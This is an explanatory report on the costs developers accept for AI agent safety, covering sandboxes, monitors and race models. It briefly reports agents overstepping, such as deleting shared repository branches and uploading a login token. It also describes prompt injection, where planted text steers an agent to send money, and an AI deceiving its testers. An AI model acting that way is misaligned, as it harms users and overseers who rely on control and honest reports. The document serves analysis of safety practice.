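# How much capability and cost developers will give up for AI agent safety

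## Agents, their protections and how the cost is counted

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending email, over many steps. Agents work on real files, accounts and servers, so their errors can do direct damage. Developers can limit that damage by isolating an agent, monitoring it, splitting its work between two models, or restricting its tools. Each protection has a safety cost, which is the money, computing and human effort it uses, the delay it adds, and the tasks it keeps the agent from completing. The largest safety cost a developer is willing to bear is its safety budget, the subject of this report. Developers fall into two groups with different interests. AI companies train the leading models, and builders are the people and firms that build or run agents on those companies' models.

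How much developers will give up for safety matters because a protection works only if people use it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has long been able to ask for approval before it runs a command. Yet according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips those checks, though some of these users may have had other safeguards.

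Meanwhile, agents are getting more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It finds that this access makes its developers more productive.

### What an agent is and what can go wrong

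Researchers have no settled definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, used four working criteria. A product had to operate with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in its environment, and cope with vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance and being able to write to a computer as well as read from it. A chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on its answer, but an agent can do harm directly.

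*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives instructions from the builder and the user and picks a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model picks its next action. That text therefore mixes trusted instructions with untrusted results, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

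Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants text in a web page, email or file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem with a set of simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker tries to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account.

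Agents also do harm when no attacker is present. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three further causes:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident inside the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.
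- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of agents on office work, counts emails to the wrong person among such harmful side effects.
- Misaligned aims: the model pursues a goal of its own.

The cause of an unwanted action affects which protection will help. A filter for planted text won't stop an overeager agent from deleting something, but a block on deletion works whatever the cause.

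### Four kinds of protection

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. The agent may still run hostile code or delete the wrong thing, but the damage stays inside. Somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability and make an opening in it for any task that needs the wider network.

A monitor is a model or program that checks an agent's actions or reasoning and can block them or raise an alert. It can err by blocking a harmless action (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). A stricter monitor usually has fewer false negatives and more false positives.

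In a dual-model design, one model plans and uses tools while another, without tools, reads untrusted text. Instructions planted in that text then reach only a model that cannot act on them. The drawback is that the planning model cannot freely change its plan in response to the text.

A tool restriction removes tools or narrows their use. An email agent might be allowed to draft messages but not send them. The restriction can be a fixed list, or a policy that a person or another model writes for the specific task.

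Researchers usually report two figures for such measures, both of which Debenedetti and colleagues defined for AgentDojo. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. For example, the testing firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. The attack success rate was 5.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review switched on, and zero for three Claude models running under Anthropic's monitor. Both figures are needed to judge a measure, because an agent that refuses every task also has an attack success rate of zero.

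### Who decides and who pays

AI companies decide how to train a model, which safeguards to ship with it and which settings apply by default. These decisions affect many agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Builders decide which tools an agent gets and whether it runs in a sandbox, though users can often loosen the builder's restrictions. Third parties, such as a customer whose records an agent leaks, have no say in these decisions and may suffer most of the loss.

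The cost of a protection can also move from users to the AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic made a monitor the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators can set a different default or turn the monitor off, and individual users can switch modes. The monitor uses some extra tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) on each action it reviews, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them. Anthropic now pays for that computing, so users have one less reason to turn the monitor off.

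Buyers who want to pay for a safer agent have little information to help them choose one. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

### What a protection takes away

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic count of safety costs, reviewing 41 papers on defences against prompt injection, collected up to October 2025. They sorted the costs into computation, compatibility with existing agents, human involvement and lost usefulness. Delay comes partly from computation but needs separate attention, because a user who barely notices the price of a check may still resent waiting for it.

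Of the 41 defences, 33 add computation. Eighteen of these rely heavily on a second large language model (the kind of AI model that drives most agents), and five add a smaller trained model. Wang and colleagues also tested several defences using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. With Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's request, the agent took about three times as long as it did without protection. Overheads vary a great deal between designs. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 2.5% more spending and 3.9% more time for a light guardrail on a coding agent, while *AgentBouncer* (2026) reports 38% more spending and 79% more time for a monitor that consults a language model.

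The engineering work that defences require varies just as widely. About half of them (22) are added from outside and leave the agent unchanged. Eight require a new prompt structure, four require a different underlying model, and seven, including dual-model designs, require a large change to the agent's architecture. A developer with a finished product may reject a design in this last group before measuring its performance.

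Ten defences require people either to write policies in advance or to approve data transfers between isolated parts of the system. Wang and colleagues leave open how much of this work users are willing or able to do.

The most serious drawback of these protections is that they prevent agents from completing some tasks. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences cannot handle "context-dependent" tasks, in which the next step depends on what the agent reads along the way, though a few of the 34 can do so with a human's help. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following the instructions in its README file. The user has authorised the agent to follow the file, but a defence that accepts only the user's own words as instructions will stop it from doing so. Such tasks are common, but the five existing benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined contained only tasks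 that the user's request fully specifies. Scores on those benchmarks therefore understate how much capability agents lose when these protections are applied.

Speed can be misleading in the same way. Progent, a defence that enforces policies on tool use, finished in 79% of the unprotected agent's time in the same tests, but largely because it refused early. It completed less than 30% of the tasks.

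A protection can damage a task that appears to have gone well. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted questions in documents and asked models to translate, edit or extract information from them. For example, a model might be asked to list every university in a text where someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford is in. It should list Stanford without answering the question, but many defended models ignored the inserted sentence and left Stanford out. Attack success rate counts this as a successful defence, even though the user gets an incomplete list. Across 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, the most secure combination resisted 99.3% of the planted questions but failed to process more than a quarter of them as data. The combination that preserved the most text answered about half of them.

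Training a model to resist attacks can reduce task completion even more. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that one small model went from completing half its tasks to completing 1%. However, a newer version of the same defence lowered another model's completion rate by only one point.

### Cost per completed task

These costs come in different units, and a developer has to compare them somehow. One formula combines spending with lost tasks:

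cost per completed task = spending per attempt ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected cost of one success from the cost of each attempt, *C*, and the probability that it succeeds, *R*. If attempts are independent, an agent needs 1/*R* attempts on average to succeed once, so the expected cost is *C*/*R*. When the agent cannot do the task at all, *R* is zero and the cost is infinite.

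In a hypothetical example, a protection both adds 20% to the cost of each attempt and lowers the success rate from 80% to 76%.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Success rate | 80% | 76% |
| Cost per completed task | $1.25 | $1.58 |

The cost per completed task rises by about 26%, and a developer who looked only at the computing bill would miss roughly a quarter of that increase.

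The formula applies only if trying again helps. Suppose instead that the protection makes five tasks in every hundred impossible and leaves the other 95 at a success rate of 80%. The overall rate is again 76%. The agent completes the 95 for $1.50 each, or $142.50. If a person has to do the remaining five at $50 each, those five cost $250, more than the other 95 combined. Lost tasks like those Wang and colleagues describe are probably closer to this case, because an isolated planner can't read the README file however many times it retries.

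Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agent software on one programming task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. If a failure costs twice as much as a success, the increase in the invented example is about 31% instead of 26%. The same paper excludes failures from its cost figures and reports completion separately, because an average of failed and completed runs describes neither. The combined figure is more useful for a budget because the developer also pays for failures, but the success rate should appear beside it. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends reporting the cost of a failure and the token limit too.

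Overheads will weigh more heavily in the formula as agents improve. The best agent in *WorkBench Revisited* completes 97.7% of the office tasks, up from 43% for the best agent in 2024. At that level, a better model has few failures left to remove, so the developer notices the extra spending and any task that the protection itself has blocked.

The formula leaves out the harm a protection prevents. In the invented example, the protection adds 33 cents to the cost of each completed task. If it prevents one $10,000 accident in every 10,000 tasks, it saves $1 per task, well above its cost. But if third parties would bear three quarters of that loss, the developer saves only 25 cents per task and is financially better off without the protection.

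### Two views of what developers will do

Some people think developers will adopt safety protections if the cost is low enough. They often call this cost an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", which the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. In their view, the most useful work is engineering that lowers this cost.

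The other view is that competition keeps spending on safety too low. A developer that makes its agent slower or less capable for the sake of safety may lose customers to rivals that don't, so it may refuse even a modest sacrifice unless they make it too.

The two views differ on several questions of fact: how large safety costs are on real work, how far engineering can reduce them, and whether users leave a protection switched on once it interrupts them. They also differ on whether AI companies will give up speed or revenue while their rivals keep going, and on whether customers, insurers or courts make unsafe agents expensive enough for the developers who run them. Costly computer security measures such as memory-safe languages, which rule out certain programming errors, did spread, but the two views differ on whether falling costs or outside pressure contributed more.

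## The case that developers will pay when protection is cheap enough

Developers have their own reasons to avoid accidents. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its builder loses money and trust, and the AI company that trained the model is embarrassed. Both will therefore give up some money or capability for safety without outside pressure. People who see the size of that sacrifice as the main obstacle don't have to assume that developers are unusually conscientious. They also don't have to assume that rivals will cooperate, since a very small sacrifice would give them almost no advantage.

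### Paying the tax or reducing it

The argument takes the term "alignment tax" from *Current work in AI alignment*, a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback (Christiano, 2020). He described the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and a more competent one, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the talk contains the first recorded use of the term, and Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

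Christiano distinguished two strategies: making companies and governments willing to accept the alignment tax, and reducing the tax until developers would accept it anyway. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, so neither strategy is needed. If the tax consumes all of a system's performance, developers can have only unaligned AI or no AI, so only reducing the tax could help.

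The EA Forum distinguishes between persuading individual actors to pay the alignment tax and helping groups coordinate to pay it. Coordination helps because companies that all pay the same tax keep their positions relative to one another. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that some policy work also improves the ability to pay. His example was the concern over publishing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text.

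Researchers can reduce the tax by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can inspect, or by finding ways to align the kinds that companies already build. Builders of agents can similarly adopt a dual-model design from the start or add a monitor to the agent they have. Christiano was concerned with what an AI is trying to do, whereas a sandbox limits damage whatever the AI is trying to do. The economic argument still applies to sandboxes because, like alignment, they require developers to give up some usefulness.

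Some of these costs fall with practice. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, divides such costs into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Alignment training for GPT-3 took his team about nine months, but by the time he wrote, the team needed about three because it could reuse so much data and code. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that expense doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it becomes a smaller share of a larger project.

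Lost performance is harder for developers to accept because it recurs every time somebody uses the model. Leike thought that even a 10% loss might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since API customers can easily switch to another model. For such products, developers may accept a loss of only a few percent. He also warned that existing alignment techniques will stop working on sufficiently capable models, and developers will then have to pay for new ones.

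*Safety tax functions* describes how the tax might change as AI becomes more capable. Weak systems need few precautions, but for stronger ones developers must pay both for more precautions and for research into what those should be. Once that research is complete, only the running cost remains. The tax therefore probably peaks at intermediate levels of capability, so developers would need their largest safety budget while researchers are still working out how to protect the systems.

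### The safety-usefulness tradeoff model

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* turns the two strategies into a model of how an AI company decides which safety measures to adopt. Its author, Buck Shlegeris, works on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they might be working against their developers. In the model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Safety can then increase if researchers invent measures that reduce risk more for the same sacrifice, or if somebody persuades the developer to sacrifice more.

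Suppose a company can choose among three measures. The figures are invented, and they assume that the reductions in risk simply add up.

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed | Risk removed per 1% of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 2% | 30% | 15% |
| Monitor on every action | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Human review of major changes | 6% | 12% | 2% |

With a budget of 7%, the company buys the sandbox and the monitor and removes 55% of the risk. It can afford all three measures, and remove 67% of the risk, if its budget rises to 13% or if engineers halve the cost of each measure, bringing the total to 6.5%.

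The second route works only if the company trades the usefulness it saves for more protection. A company that merely wants to keep risk at its present level could adopt the sandbox and the monitor, give up 3.5% of usefulness, and keep the other 3.5%. It could also treat the better protections as a reason to give its agents wider access. In either case, agents would become more useful without becoming much safer.

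Redwood Research describes two kinds of developer that fit the model. One, the "rushed reasonable developer", agrees with safety advocates about the danger but is under pressure to keep moving. It might believe that a competitor one year behind would cause a disaster if it caught up. Such a developer weighs the risk from its own AI against the risk from other people's, so it wouldn't want unlimited caution even if it cared only about preventing catastrophe. Usefulness here can mean how fast the developer progresses, as a fraction of how fast it would if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A measure that slows all the company's work by a fifth would then reduce usefulness by 20%.

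The other kind of developer cares less about the risk than the advocates do, but the advocates have some influence over the developer, and it will make concessions up to a certain cost. If the advocates can choose the concessions, they will ask for the measures they think give the most safety for that cost, and the model still predicts the outcome.

### What makes the budget larger

Evidence of danger can persuade a developer to give up more for safety if it shares its critics' aims but thinks an accident is less likely than they do. According to Redwood Research, a developer persuaded this way may even be grateful for the research. Evidence also helps the developer decide when to make these sacrifices. If tests suggest that a model is probably scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers while appearing cooperative, a long delay becomes easier to justify. However, Shlegeris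 expects the evidence to remain confusing enough for AI companies to discredit some of the warnings.

A company with a lead over its rivals also has more time to use for safety. If each further month of lead is worth less than the one before, a company with a long lead loses little by using a month of it on safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out how much time different levels of political will might provide. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, while a lead secured by the US government might allow one to three years. A leading company acting without that help might have two to nine months. If there were almost no institutional support, a small team inside the company would have to work with limited computing power.

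This reasoning implies that research that makes a company's AI more capable can also increase its safety budget, an awkward conclusion that Redwood Research accepts. The effect is weaker than it first appears because advances spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversations and hacking, so a company that speeds up to make room for more safety may not pull ahead of them.

Staff can push for a larger budget more directly. Valuable employees can threaten to leave unless the company changes its practices, and the company may agree to changes that cost less than losing those employees would. Unlike most outsiders, employees also know the company's systems well enough to choose effective measures and to see whether managers carry them out.

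In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines an AI company that largely ignores the risk that its models are misaligned, apart from about ten employees who worry about it. They have perhaps 3% of the company's compute and very little political influence. Their safety measures must use few resources and be easy to comply with, because colleagues will get them removed if they make work harder. Shlegeris still thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk. This is the most modest version of the view that developers will accept safety measures that demand little of them, since the company only has to find it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them.

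Shah objected in a reply to *Ten people on the inside* that there are "approximately zero" useful measures that make nobody's work harder. He thought Shlegeris underestimated the complexity of large companies and their production systems. He also thought the team's share of computing would likely be closer to 0.3%, because the company would value its work less than other research. Shah allowed one partial exception, a monitor that reviews the actions of agents inside the company after they happen, without delaying them. Even that would make some work harder, but he thought the team could overcome the difficulty.

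If Shah is right, a protection's computing cost is a poor guide to whether AI companies will adopt it. They may keep a monitor that uses 3% more computing in the background but drop a sandbox that costs almost nothing to run, if the sandbox forces every engineering team to change how it works.

### When pressure buys the wrong measures

Outside pressure can make a company spend more on safety without making it much safer. In the tradeoff model, the people choosing the measures want to reduce risk and know how. Redwood Research warns that when a company responds to regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, it will look for the cheapest way to satisfy them. Some of the spending may then go to "safety theater", measures that look reassuring but do little.

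The distortion depends on who applies the pressure. Employees with hasty opinions lead the company to do whatever appeases them at the lowest cost. External risk assessors concentrate on problems they can explain to their audience, so the company does too. Legislators have to choose measures in advance and prefer ones that outsiders can verify, and company lobbyists may rewrite the result. For instance, an AI company could satisfy a rule on human oversight by having its agent ask for approval before every command, even if limiting which passwords the agent has would prevent more harm.

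A legal limit on total risk would avoid much of this distortion, because each company could meet it in the cheapest effective way. Shlegeris doubts that governments will adopt one that works. He expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. A government that believed those figures would take far more drastic action than debating which level of risk to allow. Where the law does require companies to show that their risk is below a threshold, he expects the assessments to be inaccurate.

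Redwood Research recommends judging a measure in these situations by how hard it would be to get a company to adopt it. That depends partly on how much usefulness the company would sacrifice, but also on whether outsiders can understand the demand, how easily they can check compliance, and which groups support it. Shlegeris favors measures that still work when a company implements them without much conviction. He thinks outsiders can test AI control more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

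These limits narrow the claim considerably. The model fits best where the same people choose a protection, accept its drawbacks and suffer if it fails, as when a builder's agent could delete the builder's own database. It fits much less well when an AI company's agent could harm millions of strangers. In that case, Shlegeris thinks pressure from groups with different priorities may matter more than efficient compromise. He has also become less hopeful, since first writing about the idea, about what a few insiders can achieve with techniques that demand little of their company, and now puts more weight on pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices.

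### Concentrating the cost on dangerous actions

A protection that is very expensive per action can still be affordable if the agent rarely needs it. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that the usual competitive objection assumes developers pay the tax on every action. They could instead reserve specialised, heavily checked agents for the small share of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If all actions normally cost the same, the addition to the total bill is:

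added cost = share of actions treated × (cost multiplier − 1)

The formula subtracts one because the developer would have paid the normal cost anyway. If 1% of actions cost 20 times the normal amount, the total cost rises by 0.01 × 19, or 19%. In Gooen's example, 0.1% of actions cost 100 times the normal amount, which adds 9.9%, rounded to 10%. Leike makes a similar point about automated alignment research. If that work would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new AI system, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%.

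The share in the formula is the share of actions that receive the expensive treatment, which may be much larger than the share that are dangerous. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous and a selector catches them all but also flags 4% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 5% of all actions, four-fifths of them harmless, and the added cost rises from 19% to 95%.

| Actions flagged | Cost multiplier | Added cost |
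|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |
| 1% | 20 | 19% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 5% | 20 | 95% |

The selector has to be more accurate when danger is rarer and treatment is more expensive. In Gooen's example, a developer that wanted to keep the added cost below 20% could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in a thousand. Checking in stages would lower the cost. In the example with the 5% selector, if a second check on each flagged action cost as much as the action and narrowed the 5% to the 1% that are dangerous, the total added cost would be 24% instead of 95%. The first selector still has to run on every action, though, and any dangerous action it misses gets no extra protection.

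Some evidence suggests that the dangerous share of agent actions could be small. *Measuring agent autonomy*, Anthropic's study of how people use its models, found that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. Giving just those actions the twentyfold treatment would add about 15%. But an irreversible action, such as sending a routine email, may do no harm, and a reversible one can be dangerous. Changing a security setting, for example, may let an intruder in before anyone changes it back. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity in the study, so the share could be different for agents that handle payments or medical records.

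How well a developer can recognise danger in advance depends on where the danger comes from. Some tasks are plainly critical before they begin. Gooen's examples are developing leading AI models and migrating a large company's database. He expects that customers would already pay 100 times the price for a more reliable agent for some such work. In the comments on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a reader asked whether the "top n% of tasks" referred to risk or to the capability of the model. The reply again pointed to tasks with obvious stakes, such as work on a production database for a nuclear weapons programme.

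Other dangers are harder to see. An agent may misjudge the stakes by mistaking a shared database for a test copy, and a selector with the same information may make the same mistake. An ordinary edit by a coding agent can introduce a security flaw that does no damage until someone releases the program weeks later. A misaligned agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each look routine. Gooen accepts that his argument fails if risk is spread so widely that nobody can concentrate the protection, but he doesn't expect this to happen if developers make a decent effort to prevent it.

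His better answer is to arrange the work so that nobody has to recognise every dangerous action. Companies give a few trusted people access to a bank account and make everyone else send them requests, rather than trying to predict which employee will misuse it. A builder can likewise withhold a database password from its ordinary agents and route every change through one expensive, closely checked agent. The builder then has to identify the valuable systems, which is usually easier than judging each action. This does little to prevent the hidden flaw in the ordinary edit, unless the builder also checks the code thoroughly before release.

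### Designs that are safer and sell better

In a more optimistic version of the argument, some protections make developers more money than they cost. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects both to make advanced AI safer and to improve its finances within about three to twelve months. Companies would make these investments out of self-interest once they knew about them, so supporters want researchers to look for more windfalls and publicise them.

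Training on human feedback is the standard example. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* cites an Anthropic result in which this training lowered smaller models' scores on many tests but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on tests that gave them no worked examples. On tests that gave them a few, the larger models did as well as before.

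These results don't isolate the effect of safety. Human feedback teaches a model to follow instructions, which customers want, and it can also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, which some customers dislike. Leike points out that the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may carry their own tax. A model trained to do both can sell well because customers value the instruction-following more than they dislike the refusals. The company could then earn even more by selling a model that follows instructions without the refusals.

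A fair test would compare two products that differ only in the protection. The protection is a windfall if the protected product earns more after the protection's costs and causes less harm on tests that its developer didn't use to design it. The claim fails if customers switch the protection off when they can, or if the gain disappears once the other product gets the same improvements without the protection. By a stricter standard, even a profitable protection carries a cost if the company could have earned more by spending the money on ordinary improvements.

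Some protections for agents could also make developers more productive. A sandbox may let an agent work for longer without asking permission, and some programmers say the memory-safe language Rust helps them get more done. In both cases the protection removes work that people would otherwise have to do, which is a more convincing reason to expect a gain than a general hope that safe products sell.

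Even a true windfall may not last. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* compares AI with cars. Early cars were so dangerous that engineers had to make them safer before they could be useful. Later safety measures made driving less pleasant, and seat belts were very unpopular when governments first required them. Agents may follow the same course. Few people will buy an agent that often deletes the wrong file, so the first protections pay for themselves. As such failures become rare, the remaining protections guard against accidents most customers will never experience, so developers will find it harder to recover the cost through sales.

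The same essay describes a case in which the windfall is an illusion. Each new safety technique also makes the AI more helpful, and everything appears to go well, but the AI is deceiving the people who test it. Neither sales figures nor any safety test that the AI had learned to pass would reveal the deception.

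## The case that competition keeps spending on safety too low

Protections that pay for themselves should spread whichever view is right, so the disagreement is over those that cost a developer more than they bring in. Pessimists argue that developers will neglect these because other people suffer much of the harm, and because a careful developer may lose its market to a faster one. Both arguments can hold even if developers understand the danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams that understand the risks of powerful AI and still move resources away from safety to beat a competitor.

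### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In the earlier example, a protection prevented accidents costing $1 per task but saved the developer only 25 cents, so the developer would pay at most 25 cents for it. Better information doesn't close this gap, because if the developer learns that accidents are twice as common as it thought, the most it would pay rises to 50 cents, while the protection's value to society rises to $2.

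Developers don't collect all the benefits of their agents either, which gives them a reason to release them too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a company that must either release an AI system now or test it for longer. If the company has no competitors, its incentives match society's only when the harm to others divided by the company's own liability equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit.

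Suppose a release earns the company $10 million and is worth $30 million to customers beyond what they pay. If an accident would cost the company $20 million and everyone else $60 million, both the benefit and the harm to others are three times the company's own, and its incentives are right. If the accident would cost everyone else $600 million, the harm to others is 30 times the company's, and the company has too little reason to wait. For a catastrophe, that ratio could be far higher, since a company cannot pay out more than it has.

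A company without competitors can therefore spend too little on safety. Competition can reduce safety spending even if the law corrects the externality, because the first company to release wins a larger share of the market.

### A race between teams

The best-known model of this pressure comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and the race works as follows:

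1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
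4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and any of them can overtake the others by dropping precautions.

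Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, while the other team's falls to about 0.41. The other team then has a reason to lower its safety too.

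The cuts stop when neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A small cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes success less likely by *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

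*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the example it gives 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, which cuts each team's payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team made a mistake, but both would be better off if they had kept their precautions.

Suppose the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know it. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. Since the weaker team considers losing as bad as a disaster, it would accept the risk. To prevent this, the stronger team must lower its safety to 0.3, so that the weaker team can't beat its score even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 70%, and with a lead of 0.05 it would be 95%.

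Teams may also know their own capability but nobody else's. Weak teams then take the largest risks, because they need them most. The next table shows results from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for several cases, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Disaster if teams know nothing | Disaster if each knows its own capability | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
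|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, while less hostility and a greater role for skill always reduce it. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a team strong enough to take precautions without losing its lead.

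The finding that ignorance is safest is less certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) report in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that a 2022 version of the technology races paper found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

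### Leaders with room to be careful

In the race model, however, a team far enough ahead chooses complete safety. Jensen and colleagues find something similar when they vary the price that developers pay for computing. If one developer gets it cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend freely on precautions and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. But a modest discount can increase the risk, because the developer uses the extra computing to compete harder. The reassuring result also assumes that the developer wants only to win. A developer that gains from having advanced AI sooner, even without a rival, will not use all of its lead for safety.

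A lead can also make the other competitors more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of competing states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a capable state slightly behind a bitter enemy cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weaker or less hostile state waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology.

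Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that "burning a lead" on safety gives a company only as much time as the lead itself. Companies that race to gain a lead for this purpose may end up with a very small one.

### When cheaper safety buys speed

In a model built by Trager and four co-authors, competition can cancel the benefit of the protections that optimists expect engineers to make cheap enough for developers to accept. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why. If researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and every company adopts it, each company can build a more capable and riskier system than before at the same level of danger, and competition pushes it to do so. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a developer might give an agent wider access because it has a better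 sandbox.

Risk compensation is weakest among the most reckless companies. A company that already builds the most capable system it can cannot trade extra safety for more performance, so any improvement in safety reduces its risk. A moderately careful company has held back some performance and may release it when safety improves. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small improvements may achieve little among moderately careful companies and that only very large ones are sure to help. In the model, an improvement can even raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold.

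Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research might be lost to faster racing. The model follows three AI companies through a period in which AI does more and more of the AI research. At first, each company uses half its computing for capability research and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. If safety research became 25% more productive and no company changed speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by raising capability research to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain.

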